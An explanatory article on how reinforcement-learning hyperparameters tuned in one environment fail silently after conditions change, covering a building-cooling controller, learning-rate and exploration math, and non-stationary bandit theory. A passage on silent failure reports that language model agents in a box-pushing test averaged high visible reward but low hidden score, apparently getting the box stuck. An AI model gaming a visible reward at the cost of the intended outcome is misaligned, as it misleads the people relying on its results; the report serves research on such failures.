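# Hyperparameters tuned in one environment and their silent failure after the world changes

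## What hyperparameters are and how they can fail unnoticed

A hyperparameter is a constant that a person or a search procedure sets for a learning system, rather than one the system learns from data in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, depends on many hyperparameters, such as how often the program tries a random action and how far each new result moves its estimates. Developers usually try several values and keep the best. Those values suit the conditions of the trial, but conditions can change after release without any sign that the values no longer suit them.

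### A controller that cools a building

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane Technologies ran at two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller is the agent, the part that makes decisions. Its environment is everything those decisions affect or depend on, including the chillers, pumps, cooling towers, weather and people indoors. Every five minutes the agent reads 50 sensor values and issues 12 commands, such as a target temperature for the chilled water. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Here the reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose commands in each situation.

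The designers left comfort out of this reward and handled it through 24 limits on sensor readings, alongside 59 limits on the commands themselves. Before each decision, the software samples 100,000 permitted sets of commands, discards those it predicts will breach a sensor limit, and scores the rest. In three-month trials, the controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than Trane's rule-based controllers, and stayed within the sensor limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as two live field experiments, which is less than a lasting rollout.

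The controller predicts energy use with neural networks, whose weights are learned parameters that daily training on the plant's records adjusts. Engineers set the hyperparameters by hand, including how far ahead the networks predict, how often the agent explores, and how much weight it gives to disagreement among its networks. In the published algorithm, this last constant steers the agent towards uncertain actions when it explores and away from them otherwise. It also sets the margin that the agent keeps from each predicted limit, so an engineer who adjusted it to collect more informative data would change that margin too.

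The distinction between hyperparameters and learned parameters can blur because some algorithms adjust their own constants. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) therefore defines hyperparameters as the values in place at the start of a run. If an algorithm adapts its learning rate, the constants that govern the adaptation are the hyperparameters.

### Exploration rate, temperature and learning rate

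Write Q(a) for the agent's current estimate of the reward that action a will bring in the long run. The exploration rate, ε (epsilon), is the share of steps on which the agent takes a random action instead of the one it rates best:

with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest Q(a); with probability ε, take any action at random.

With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action it rates highest on 91% of steps, because random draws sometimes pick that action too. A higher ε keeps the agent's estimates of the other actions more current, but the agent spends more steps on actions that look worse.

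Temperature, τ (tau), sets how random a choice is when the agent weighs all its options by their ratings. In the common "softmax" rule the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), with the sum running over all actions b.

In an example from the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, an agent at temperature 1 picks an action rated two points below another about 14% as often. At temperature 4 the figure would be 61%, and at 0.5 less than 2%. The lower the temperature, the more the agent favors the top-rated action, even when the rating is wrong. The effect of a given temperature depends on the units of reward, because dividing every rating (Q) by ten does the same thing as multiplying the temperature by ten. The entropy coefficient, a related constant that several papers also call a temperature, is the weight that a training objective gives to keeping the policy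 random.

The learning rate, α (alpha), also called the step size, is how far each new piece of data moves the system's estimates or weights. For a simple running estimate, with R the newest reward, the update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (R − Q(a)).

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, each new reward moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that reward. In a neural network, the learning rate scales every adjustment to the weights. A higher rate lets the learner follow real changes faster but also makes it respond more to noise.

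These constants may be fixed, scheduled (changing on a timetable set in advance) or adaptive (changing in response to data). *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes a decoy computer network for studying attackers, gives a typical list: a learning rate of 0.001 and an exploration rate that starts at 1.0 and declines to 0.01. The paper states that these values "are not guaranteed to be optimal for the target environment" and leaves checking them until after deployment.

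### Tuning, and the changes that come after it

Tuning means trying several hyperparameter values and keeping the one with the highest average score over several runs in the development environment. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of score against value. A flat curve suggests that almost any value will do, while a sharp peak suggests that the algorithm will be hard to set up in a new environment.

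The winning score also tends to be too high. If a hundred equally good settings are each measured with some noise, the top scorer was probably lucky. Some drop from the tuning score after release is therefore normal even if nothing in the world has changed, and is weak evidence of any other cause. Running the winner again with fresh random seeds removes most of this bias, but a more basic problem remains. Reinforcement learning has no general method for choosing values for deployment, as Patterson and colleagues concede. Supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, has cross-validation, which scores each value on data held back from training.

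Simulators hide the harm that bad hyperparameter values can do. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that a researcher who tunes in simulation resets the world for every candidate value and then discards all the bad runs. In a real building, a bad value could mean a week of poor cooling for the occupants. Tuning therefore happens mostly before release, when mistakes do no harm, and the deployed system keeps the values chosen then.

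Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers built a system and those in which it runs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by which part of the problem changes and illustrates them in a small grid world. The agent may start from a different side of the grid, stationary obstacles may begin to move, the rewards may change size, or the agent's view may shift by one cell. The software that carries out the policy can also change.

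An environment is non-stationary if its rewards or dynamics change while the agent is running. Moving a controller to a second building produces a shift even if both buildings are stable. The plants that Luo and colleagues worked on were non-stationary. Dirt and mineral scale reduced the chillers' efficiency over months to years, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them, and engineers several times changed the code that passed commands to the equipment. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) separates abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring changes. It also distinguishes "real" drift, in which the right answer for a familiar input changes, from "virtual" drift, in which unfamiliar inputs arrive and the old answers stay valid. Real drift makes old data misleading, so the learning rate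 matters more than it does under virtual drift.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

The effect of an unsuitable value after release depends on whether the system is still learning. In a frozen system, whose weights no longer change, the learning rate has already shaped the weights, and altering it now would have no effect. The only constants that still affect behavior are those the system uses to choose actions or outputs: the temperature, the exploration rate if the developers left some randomness in, and any decision threshold or safety margin. For example, a language model's temperature still affects every word it produces after training is over.

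In a system that keeps learning, the learning rate and the exploration schedule also continue to affect behaviour. The cooling controller, for example, retrains each day on everything collected so far, adding about 300 examples to a record that grows by some 10,000 a month. After one month a new day makes up about 3% of the data, and after a year it would make up about 0.3%, so even this harmless-looking choice makes the controller slower to respond to change over time. Schedules can cause a similar problem because most of them depend on a step count. Once an exploration rate has fallen to 0.01, it stays there even if the environment changes, and an agent with ten actions then tries any particular unfavoured one about once in a thousand steps.

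A shift can also hurt either type of system through its learned weights, in which case changing the temperature or exploration rate may not help much. To attribute the failure to a hyperparameter, an investigator has to show that a different value would have done better under the new conditions. Much of the evidence on distribution shift doesn't include that comparison.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a loss of performance or safety that sets off none of the alarms the operators watch. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a system as failing silently when it is in a failing state but every deployed measurement still returns a value from its normal range. Bajaj separates failures that a known monitor would have caught, had anyone installed it, from failures that no function of the available signals could have caught. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents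 as silent. That figure can't be used to estimate how often hyperparameters fail silently, because the leading examples are invented legal citations, a chatbot's false promise of a refund and faulty post office accounts, and because the scheme makes one category of failure silent by definition.

Hyperparameter failures go unnoticed for three main reasons: the measured reward doesn't capture the harm, the decline is too slow to stand out from the noise, or the operators set the alarm before conditions changed.

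*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments for studying harm that the reward doesn't measure. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers wanted. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) examines one in which an agent must get past a box. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns 45 points of visible reward, while a detour that keeps it movable earns 43. The hidden score deducts ten points for the corner route, lowering it to 35, and leaves the detour at 43. A developer who tuned on visible reward would keep whichever settings found the corner route most reliably. When *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language model agents in the box environment, they averaged 32.3 on visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden score. The gap of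 9.5 is close to the full penalty, which suggests that the agents got the box stuck nearly every time.

Regret is the total reward an agent loses over time by not always taking the best action. It is also hard to see, because operators can log only the reward the agent received. If a better action has appeared and the agent no longer explores, the logs may look exactly as they did before.

Slow decline can also escape monitoring because normal variation hides it. Suppose that a building's daily energy use varies by 10% (one standard deviation) with weather and occupancy, and that an outdated setting wastes 1%. If the days are independent, a plain comparison of averages needs about 800 days before and 800 days after the change for the difference to reach two standard errors. Luo and colleagues reduced this noise by alternating controllers daily and comparing only hours with similar temperature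 and load. Even so, they could not test individual design choices within the trial, so their results cannot show whether a different exploration rate would have saved more. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, describes a data table in the company's app store that was out of date for six months. Refreshing it raised the rate of app installs by 2%, though the system had worked reasonably well until then. In other settings, performance can't be measured directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that the correct answers may be unavailable after deployment when a model predicts events far in the future.

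Alarms also rely on constants that can become outdated. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a hand-set threshold, such as one for marking email as spam, may become invalid when the model behind it updates on new data. Purpose-built monitors have the same problem. The one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when errors rise too far above their level under "nominal conditions", meaning those in which the model was known to work. The safety monitor in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its safety constants from training runs, and its designers used validation data to select the rate of violations it tolerates. Both monitors need a reference point, but one taken from the old conditions may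 be wrong for the new ones. Alarms based on the size of a shift can also mislead. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates, losing a whole group of data columns might do little harm, while a short delay in one other input could do a great deal.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much damage old settings do. Mathematical analysis can show exactly how the best value changes with the environment and how much regret a wrong value causes, but only for models simple enough to solve. Benchmark experiments measure hyperparameter sensitivity, the performance an algorithm loses when one setting must serve all environments instead of being tuned for each, but they usually keep each environment fixed. Experiments that change the environment after tuning are more relevant, and some of them count safety violations, events the designer has marked as forbidden or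 undesirable, separately from reward. Trials of adaptive schedules can show whether adjusting a constant in response to data recovers the lost performance, and language model experiments can show whether the same problems occur with sampling temperature and fine-tuning. Records of deployed systems are the only direct evidence of what happens in use, but they rarely isolate the effect of a single constant, and they omit failures nobody noticed.

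## Mathematical analysis: how the best setting depends on the environment

In a few simple learning problems, a formula gives the best hyperparameter value in terms of some property of the environment, such as how fast it drifts or how large its rewards are. The same algebra shows how much of the harm from an outdated value an operator could see.

### A learning rate for a drifting quantity

Suppose an agent estimates the average reward of one action, and the true average changes at every step by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each reward equals the true average plus noise of variance r. The agent keeps the running estimate described in the previous section, with learning rate α.

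Write e for the error, meaning the estimate minus the true average. One update shrinks the old error by a factor of 1 − α, adds α times the noise in the newest reward, and subtracts the latest movement of the true average:

new e = (1 − α) e + α × noise − drift.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. After a long run the variance of the error settles at a constant E, which must satisfy E = (1 − α)² E + α² r + q. Solving for E gives

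E = (q + α² r) / (α(2 − α)).

When α is small, this is close to q/(2α) + αr/2. The first part is lag, the error from following the drift too slowly, and the second is noise that leaks into the estimate. Setting the derivative of the exact expression to zero gives α² r + αq − q = 0, and if the drift is small compared with the noise, the solution is close to

α = √(q/r).

When r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best learning rate is about 0.01, and the mean squared error is 0.010. If q rises to 0.01, a typical movement per step grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and the error at the old learning rate rises to 0.51. A rate of 0.095 would give an error of 0.105, so keeping the old rate makes the error about five times larger than necessary.

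The agent can't observe this error because it doesn't know the true average. It can only compare each new reward with its estimate, and the mean square of that difference is E + r. This visible error rises from 1.01 to 1.51, so a fiftyfold increase in the true error appears in the logs as a 50% increase.

An operator who noticed the 50% increase might still draw the wrong conclusion, because the visible error would also be 1.51 if the drift had stayed at 0.0001 and the noise variance had risen from 1 to 1.5. The best learning rate is much higher with more drift but slightly lower (0.008) with more noise. The average error alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but the correlation between successive prediction errors would be a good alarm if the operator logged it. When the learning rate is too low for the drift, the estimate stays on the same side of the truth for long stretches,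 and the correlation is 0.33. With more noise it is close to zero, and at the best learning rate it is exactly zero.

The table compares three learning rates under slow drift (q = 0.0001) and fast drift (q = 0.01), with r = 1 throughout.

| Learning rate | True error, slow drift | Visible error, slow drift | True error, fast drift | Visible error, fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.010 | 0.508 | 1.508 |
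| 0.03 | 0.017 | 1.017 | 0.184 | 1.184 |
| 0.095 | 0.050 | 1.050 | 0.105 | 1.105 |

Under slow drift, the visible error is less than 1% lower at 0.01 than at 0.03, so an engineer who picks the setting with the lowest visible error would choose 0.01. If the drift later speeds up, the true error at 0.01 is nearly three times the true error at 0.03.

Some learners lower the learning rate as data accumulate. With α = 1/n at step n, the estimate is the plain average of all rewards so far, which is ideal if nothing changes. Under drift, the squared lag grows as roughly qn/3, so even with the slow drift in the table it would exceed 1 after about 30,000 steps. A low learning rate also slows adjustment to sudden changes. After a jump in the true average, a learner with α = 0.01 needs 69 steps to close half the gap, while one with α = 0.095 needs seven.

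This model describes one number that drifts at a steady rate. A neural network's learning rate acts on many weights, and √(q/r) doesn't give its best value. The trade-off between lag and noise remains, but other problems, such as unstable training, may limit the learning rate first.

### An exploration rate for finding changes and avoiding hazards

With K actions and exploration rate ε, an agent tries any particular unfavoured action on a fraction ε/K of steps. If that action becomes the best one, the agent next tries it after K/ε steps on average. With ten actions, the average wait is 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and 100 steps at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, there is a 5% chance that the agent still hasn't tried the action 3,000 steps after the change.

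A single try is seldom enough to change the ranking. Suppose that the favourite action gives a reward of 1, and that the neglected one used to give 0, is still rated 0, and now gives 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try moves the rating a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.5, so the rating passes 1 on the eleventh try. At ε = 0.01 that takes about 11,000 steps, and the agent misses out on 0.5 of reward on nearly all of them. With a learning rate of 0.01 it would take 110 tries, or about 110,000 steps. Lowering the exploration rate and lowering the learning rate both lengthen the delay, and their effects multiply, so an engineer who tests them one at a time could miss the problem. It would not show up as a drop in the logged average reward either, because the occasional random tries of the neglected action now raise that average by 0.0015 per step.

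A higher exploration rate shortens the wait but also causes more accidents. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid in which the agent must walk from one corner to another beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The textbook compares two learning methods at ε = 0.1. Q-learning rates each action as if the agent would choose perfectly from then on, so it learns the short route along the edge, where random moves sometimes send the agent over. Sarsa includes the random moves in its ratings, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and earns more reward during training.

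A simplified version shows how the risk depends on ε. Let the agent take ten steps along the edge with four possible moves at each, one of them fatal, and ignore the detours that harmless random moves would cause. The chance of a fall is

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰,

which is 22% at ε = 0.1 and 2.5% at ε = 0.01. At the textbook's price of 100 per fall, these risks cost about 22 and 2.5 per walk. The widest detour on the textbook's grid adds four steps. The edge is therefore the better route at ε = 0.01 and much the worse one at ε = 0.1. Suppose that an agent learned its route at 0.01 and an engineer then raised the rate to 0.1 to help it find changes sooner. The agent would go on walking along the edge, and falling on more than a fifth of its walks, until it had learned a new route.

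The same exploration rate can therefore be too low to find a change and too high to be safe near a new hazard. Making ε ten times smaller would make falls about ten times rarer and the wait to find a change ten times longer. Designers can ease this tradeoff by limiting random moves to actions they have reason to think safe, as Luo and colleagues did when their cooling controller discarded commands that it predicted would breach a limit. But this protection relies on predictions that also come from the old conditions. The calculation leaves out mistakes in what the agent has learned, which contribute to the violations measured in experiments.

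### A temperature for a given scale of reward

With two actions, the softmax rule from the previous section reduces to

P(worse action) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap/τ)),

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings, so only the ratio of the gap to the temperature τ matters. At τ = 1 and a gap of 2, the agent takes the worse action 12% of the time, or about once in eight steps. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, it takes the worse action 45% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. If the gap grows to 20, the probability falls to about two in a billion, and the average wait between tries is 485 million steps.

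A temperature tuned for gaps of around 2 would therefore produce near-random behaviour if rewards shrank tenfold and almost no exploration if they grew tenfold. Even a change of units can cause this, because recording rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every gap by 100. Automatic rescaling of rewards removes the effect of units, but it needs its own constant to set how quickly the scale adjusts to new data.

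While the ratings are right, the expected loss per step from randomness is the gap times the probability of choosing the worse action. For two actions, this loss never exceeds 0.28τ, because the agent chooses the worse action less often as the gap grows. This limit covers only harm included in the reward. The loss from too little randomness has no such limit. If the neglected action becomes much better than the favourite, an agent with a gap of 20 in its old ratings will almost certainly never detect the change.

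In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derived a rule under which the best entropy coefficient grows with the square root of the size of the drift.

### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

These examples assume a particular kind of change. More general results exist for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown payoffs and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Its choices have no lasting effect on the environment, so bandits leave out much of what makes reinforcement learning hard. A difficulty that appears in a bandit will therefore usually appear in richer problems too.

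Researchers measure performance in a changing bandit by dynamic regret, which is regret measured against whichever option is best at each step:

dynamic regret = Σ (best average reward at step t − average reward of the option chosen at step t).

Static regret instead compares the agent with the single option that was best overall. If two options pay 1 and 0 and swap payoffs halfway through, an agent that never switches has zero static regret, even though it earns 1 less than the better option on half of its steps. Low static regret is therefore not evidence that an agent copes with change.

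How well any agent can do depends on how much the environment can change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit this change with a variation budget V. The largest change in any option's average reward at each step, summed over all T steps, may not exceed V. One jump from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 0.5 to this sum, and so does a drift of 0.0001 per step that lasts 5,000 steps.

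Besbes and his co-authors proved that no policy can guarantee a dynamic regret below a constant times (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The theorem covers rewards of 0 or 1 and budgets between 1/K and T/K. Their proof divides the run into batches and makes one option slightly better in each batch, without telling the agent which. If the advantage is around 1/√W in a batch of W steps, random noise hides it for most of the batch, and the agent loses about √W. Over T/W batches, the total loss is about T/√W. Shorter batches increase this total, but each change of the best option uses up some of the budget. The shortest batches the budget allows have a length of about (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting that length gives a total loss of about V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

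The same paper gives a policy that comes close to this limit. It runs Exp3, an algorithm that gives more weight to options with higher rewards and also picks uniformly at random on a share γ of steps, and it erases everything Exp3 has learned at regular intervals. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper sets the window between restarts to

W = (K log K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3), rounded up,

and γ to √(K log K / ((e − 1)W)), capped at 1, where e is 2.718. The resulting regret exceeds the lower limit by no more than a constant and a factor that depends on the logarithm of K.

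Both settings depend on the variation budget, V. If V is eight times larger, the best window is a quarter as long and the best rate of random choice is twice as high. With ten options, 100,000 steps and V = 1, the rule restarts about every 6,130 steps and chooses at random on 4.7% of steps. With V = 8, it restarts about every 1,530 steps and chooses at random on 9.3% of steps.

In a rough version of the bound, Exp3 loses about √W per window while it learns, or T/√W in total, and up to about WV more because rewards move inside the windows. The sum T/√W + WV is smallest when W is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). If V rises eightfold and the engineer keeps the old W, the sum is 1.7 times its new minimum, and if V rises 64-fold, it is 5.5 times. By this measure, only moderate mistakes about the rate of change are tolerable. These ratios compare worst-case bounds, though, and real losses may differ.

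Besbes and his co-authors also simulated the policy on two options with smoothly alternating rewards, averaging 20,000 runs for each setting. Over horizons T of 3,000 to 40,000 steps, regret grew faster than the formula suggests. With a fixed budget of 3, it grew as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted two thirds. When the budget grew with the square root of T, the measured power was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83.

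An algorithm can forget old data by resetting periodically, using a sliding window of recent data, or gradually discounting older data. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) showed that all three methods achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget. Each method has a constant that sets how fast it forgets, so an engineer who switches methods still has to estimate how fast the world will change.

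### Low regret in a stable world means slow detection

An engineer can apply the restart rule if the budget is known. Tuning in a stable simulator in effect sets the budget to zero. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proved that a policy that performs well in a stable environment must perform poorly in some changing environments.

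Their theorem compares two worlds. In the stable world, the average rewards never change, and one option, call it the neglected one, is never the best. In the changing world, the neglected option becomes the best for a single stretch that begins at a random time, and afterwards it returns to its old level. Write R(stable) and R(change) for a policy's expected regret over T steps in each. Then

R(change) ≥ C × T / R(stable),

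where C is a positive constant that depends on the gaps between the options and on how easily the rewards reveal the improvement.

Every try of the neglected option adds to regret in the stable world, so a policy with low stable regret must make few tries. Over a long run, this leaves long intervals with almost no tries. If the improvement falls within one of these intervals, the policy has too little data to distinguish the two worlds and continues as before. For example, a policy that tries the neglected option 100 times in a million steps does so once every 10,000 steps on average, so a temporary improvement could begin and end between tries.

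The theorem assumes bounded rewards that stay constant except at the two breakpoints. It also assumes that, in the stable world, the policy tries the neglected option at least a few times but on no more than a limited share of steps. It applies to both randomized and deterministic policies. The theorem covers only changes in the neglected option. If the agent's current favourite gets worse instead, this argument implies no delay, because the agent has plenty of data on that option.

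UCB-1, a standard bandit algorithm, picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less often. In a stable world its regret grows only as the logarithm of T, which is the best possible rate. The theorem implies that its regret in the changing world must grow at least as fast as T/log T, or about 72,000 over a million steps, leaving constants aside. No policy can keep both regrets below the order of √T, which is 1,000 here, but Garivier and Moulines showed that UCB with a sliding window gets within a logarithmic factor of that bound. They set the window in proportion to √(T log T / number of changes), so four times as many changes halve the window. Setting the window this way also requires knowing the number of changes in advance.

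Tuning in a stable environment selects the settings with the lowest R(stable). The theorem implies that, past a certain point, reducing R(stable) further raises the minimum loss after a change. The development results do not show this increase.

Garivier and Moulines also simulated a different delay. Three options paid out with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third option's probability was 0.9 from step 3,000 to step 5,000 of a 10,000-step run. UCB-1 found the improvement quickly, because it had tried the third option so rarely that the bonus was still large. When the third option fell back to 0.4, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the first, because it averages all its data equally. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes 8,000 more at 0.4 to bring the mean down to the first option's 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained. The bonus shortens the delay somewhat.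 The versions with a window or a discount, which Garivier and Moulines had tuned to the known horizon and number of changes, recovered much sooner.

It might seem that an environment with little noise would avoid the problem, since one look at an option would then reveal its value. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, showed that the need to keep checking remains even when rewards contain no noise at all, because an unused option can improve without affecting the rewards of the one in use. For noiseless rewards and a single hidden improvement of known size g, Zhang worked out how much loss after a change a policy must accept if its regret in a stable world may not exceed r. With n alternatives, the answer, up to a constant factor, is

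g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn), or gT if that is smaller.

With nine alternatives, a million steps and an improvement of 0.5, the formula gives a loss of about 157,000 after a change if the policy may lose only 10 in the stable world. Allowing a loss of 100 in the stable world reduces the loss after a change to about 23,000, and allowing 1,000 reduces it to about 3,700. The first few checks reduce the loss by far the most, so a developer can greatly limit the loss after a change by accepting a small loss in the stable world. The result covers only this narrow family of problems, in which a single check is enough to identify the improvement. Noisy rewards would make each check less informative.

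Zhang's analysis also contains a policy that would fail silently if given the wrong variation budget V. The policy tries every option once and permanently drops any whose reward is more than 2V below the best. If the total variation stays within V, no dropped option can become the best. With V set to 0.1, the policy drops every option more than 0.2 behind. If rewards then move by 0.5, the best option may be one that the policy will never try again, so no later observation can correct the mistake. Zhang warns against using this filter without a valid bound on the variation.

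### Methods that claim to need no prior knowledge

If the best setting depends on a rate of change that nobody knows, an obvious remedy is an algorithm that works it out while running. Cheung and colleagues proposed one, Bandit-over-Reinforcement-Learning. Wei and Luo (2021) explain in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that such approaches run copies of an algorithm with different settings and use a second learner to pick among them. The second learner gets results only from the copy it picks, so it learns slowly. In the problems with states that Cheung and colleagues studied, this adds a term of order T^(3/4) to regret. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), again ignoring constants.

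Wei and Luo's own method, MASTER, was meant to avoid that drawback. It takes an algorithm designed for a stable world and starts copies of it at random times, with planned durations of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. At each step it follows the running copy with the shortest planned duration. Short copies are meant to catch large changes quickly, and long ones to catch small changes that take more data to detect. MASTER restarts everything if one test finds that recent rewards are much higher than the algorithm's optimistic forecasts, or if a second test finds that they are much lower.

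Wei and Luo stated that in most settings MASTER's dynamic regret is on the order of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stable periods. These are the best possible rates even for an algorithm that is given L and V. The result assumes that the underlying algorithm produces an optimistic forecast of the best available reward, and that its forecasts and regret stay within certain limits while the world is nearly stable. For continuing problems with states and no natural end point, the method must also be given how long it can take to get from one state to another. Otherwise, its regret includes the extra T^(3/4) term.

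*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) examines the constants that these rates leave out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that MASTER's tests measure can't exceed 1, but the thresholds are far higher than that in any run of ordinary length. In a run of 100,000 steps, the paper's formulas put the lowest possible threshold at about 35 for the first test and 12 for the second. According to its theorem, a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps for both tests to be able to fire. The cooling controller in the previous section, which made a decision every five minutes, would take about 11,800 years to reach that number. By the same formulas, the second test could fire alone in runs of about 80 million steps or more. For a two-option bandit with the constants Wei and Luo proposed, the theorem's minimum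 rises to 143 billion steps.

MASTER's regret guarantee has a similar problem. Over a run of T steps, even an agent that earns nothing has a regret of at most T. Gerogiannis and his co-authors calculated that MASTER's bound stays above T until the run exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, so up to that length every possible policy satisfies the guarantee.

They then simulated five-option bandits for up to 100,000 steps, with 4,000 runs per setting. In every setting they report, MASTER declared no changes and performed about as well as an algorithm that restarts at random on 5% of steps. Methods with a conventional statistical change detector did much better. When ten changes of 0.1 to 0.4 occurred at even intervals, one such method declared 8.3 changes on average. When the ten changes were much smaller, it declared only 1.2, so a working detector can still miss most small changes.

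MASTER's theory is also in question, because *DARLING* (2026) reports an error in one of the lemmas behind its regret bound and describes an easy repair as unlikely. The bound may still be true, and someone may prove it in another way. The error does not affect earlier methods for simple bandits. Wei and Luo credit Auer and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, with achieving near-optimal regret in that setting without knowing the rate of change.

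Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), the critics of MASTER, propose a replacement in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. Their method combines a standard bandit algorithm with a change detector and a schedule of forced tries. The forced tries are needed because a good bandit algorithm soon stops sampling the options where a change might happen, as Garivier and Moulines's theorem suggests. After each detected change, the method restarts the bandit algorithm from scratch. Using it doesn't require knowing how often or how much the world changes, but it does require knowing the length of the run and a limit on the noise. Its guarantee also holds only if every change is large enough to detect and the changes are far enough apart.

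Those conditions are strict. In the paper's experiments on linear bandits, which last 50,000 steps and monitor ten actions, the theoretical schedule calls for one round of ten forced tries roughly every 165,600 steps at first. The agent would make its ten tries at the start and, unless it restarted, never make any more. The theory also requires that the first change come after several such rounds, which is impossible in a run of 50,000 steps. The paper states that its experiments didn't impose this condition. The method still did well there, partly because the detector also watched the rewards that the bandit algorithm collected by itself. Across nine kinds of bandit problem, the method beat its competitors. These results are good experimental evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

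The 2024 simulations also provide some evidence against forced exploration, because two detector-based methods without it did better than the one with it. Those bandits had only five options, and the underlying algorithms still tried all of them occasionally, so the result may not extend to problems with hundreds of options.

The advantage of detection also depends on how fast the environment drifts. The 2026 experiments compared the detector with WeightUCB, which gradually discounts old data and was given the true amount of variation in each run. Under the slowest drift tested, WeightUCB had 7.3 times as much regret as the detector in one type of bandit and 3.4 times as much in another. As the drift grew faster, WeightUCB overtook the detector in two of the three types and came within 3–4% of it in the third. Under fast drift, the old estimates become wrong before the detector has enough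 data to justify a restart. An engineer who adopts a detector to avoid estimating the rate of change therefore still has to guess whether the drift will be fast or slow.

No single policy can match every tuned policy. For noiseless rewards, Zhang proved that a policy that must handle all variation budgets has, in the worst case, at least on the order of (T/K)^(1/4) times the regret of a policy tuned to the true budget. With ten options (K) and a million steps (T), this factor is about 18, ignoring constants.

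## Benchmark experiments: how far settings carry over between environments

In 2018 Henderson and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which researchers still cite as early evidence that small changes to hyperparameters can greatly alter an algorithm's performance. Several groups have since measured the effect with tens of thousands to millions of training runs. These groups study neural networks with many hyperparameters. Nobody has a formula for such networks like those in the previous section, so the groups have to test a setting in another environment to learn how it performs there.

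### The cost of one setting for all environments

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity over a chosen group of environments. A "setting" here is a complete list of values, one for each hyperparameter. The definition is

sensitivity = (average over environments of the best score in each) − (best average score of any single setting).

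Suppose that three settings get these scores in two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With separate tuning, an engineer would use A in environment 1 and B in environment 2, for an average of 0.95. The best single setting for both is C, which averages 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

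This calculation assumes that the engineer can test both environments before choosing. If only environment 1 exists during development, the engineer keeps A. When environment 2 replaces it, A scores 0.2 where B would have scored 0.9, a loss of 0.7. With two environments, the loss from such a change is always at least twice the sensitivity, which is the smallest average loss that any single setting can achieve. This is because the best setting for environment 1 loses nothing there, so its average loss over both environments is half its loss in environment 2. With more environments the factor is smaller, but the average loss in the other environments is still larger than the sensitivity, so a low sensitivity score doesn't guarantee that old settings will lose little.

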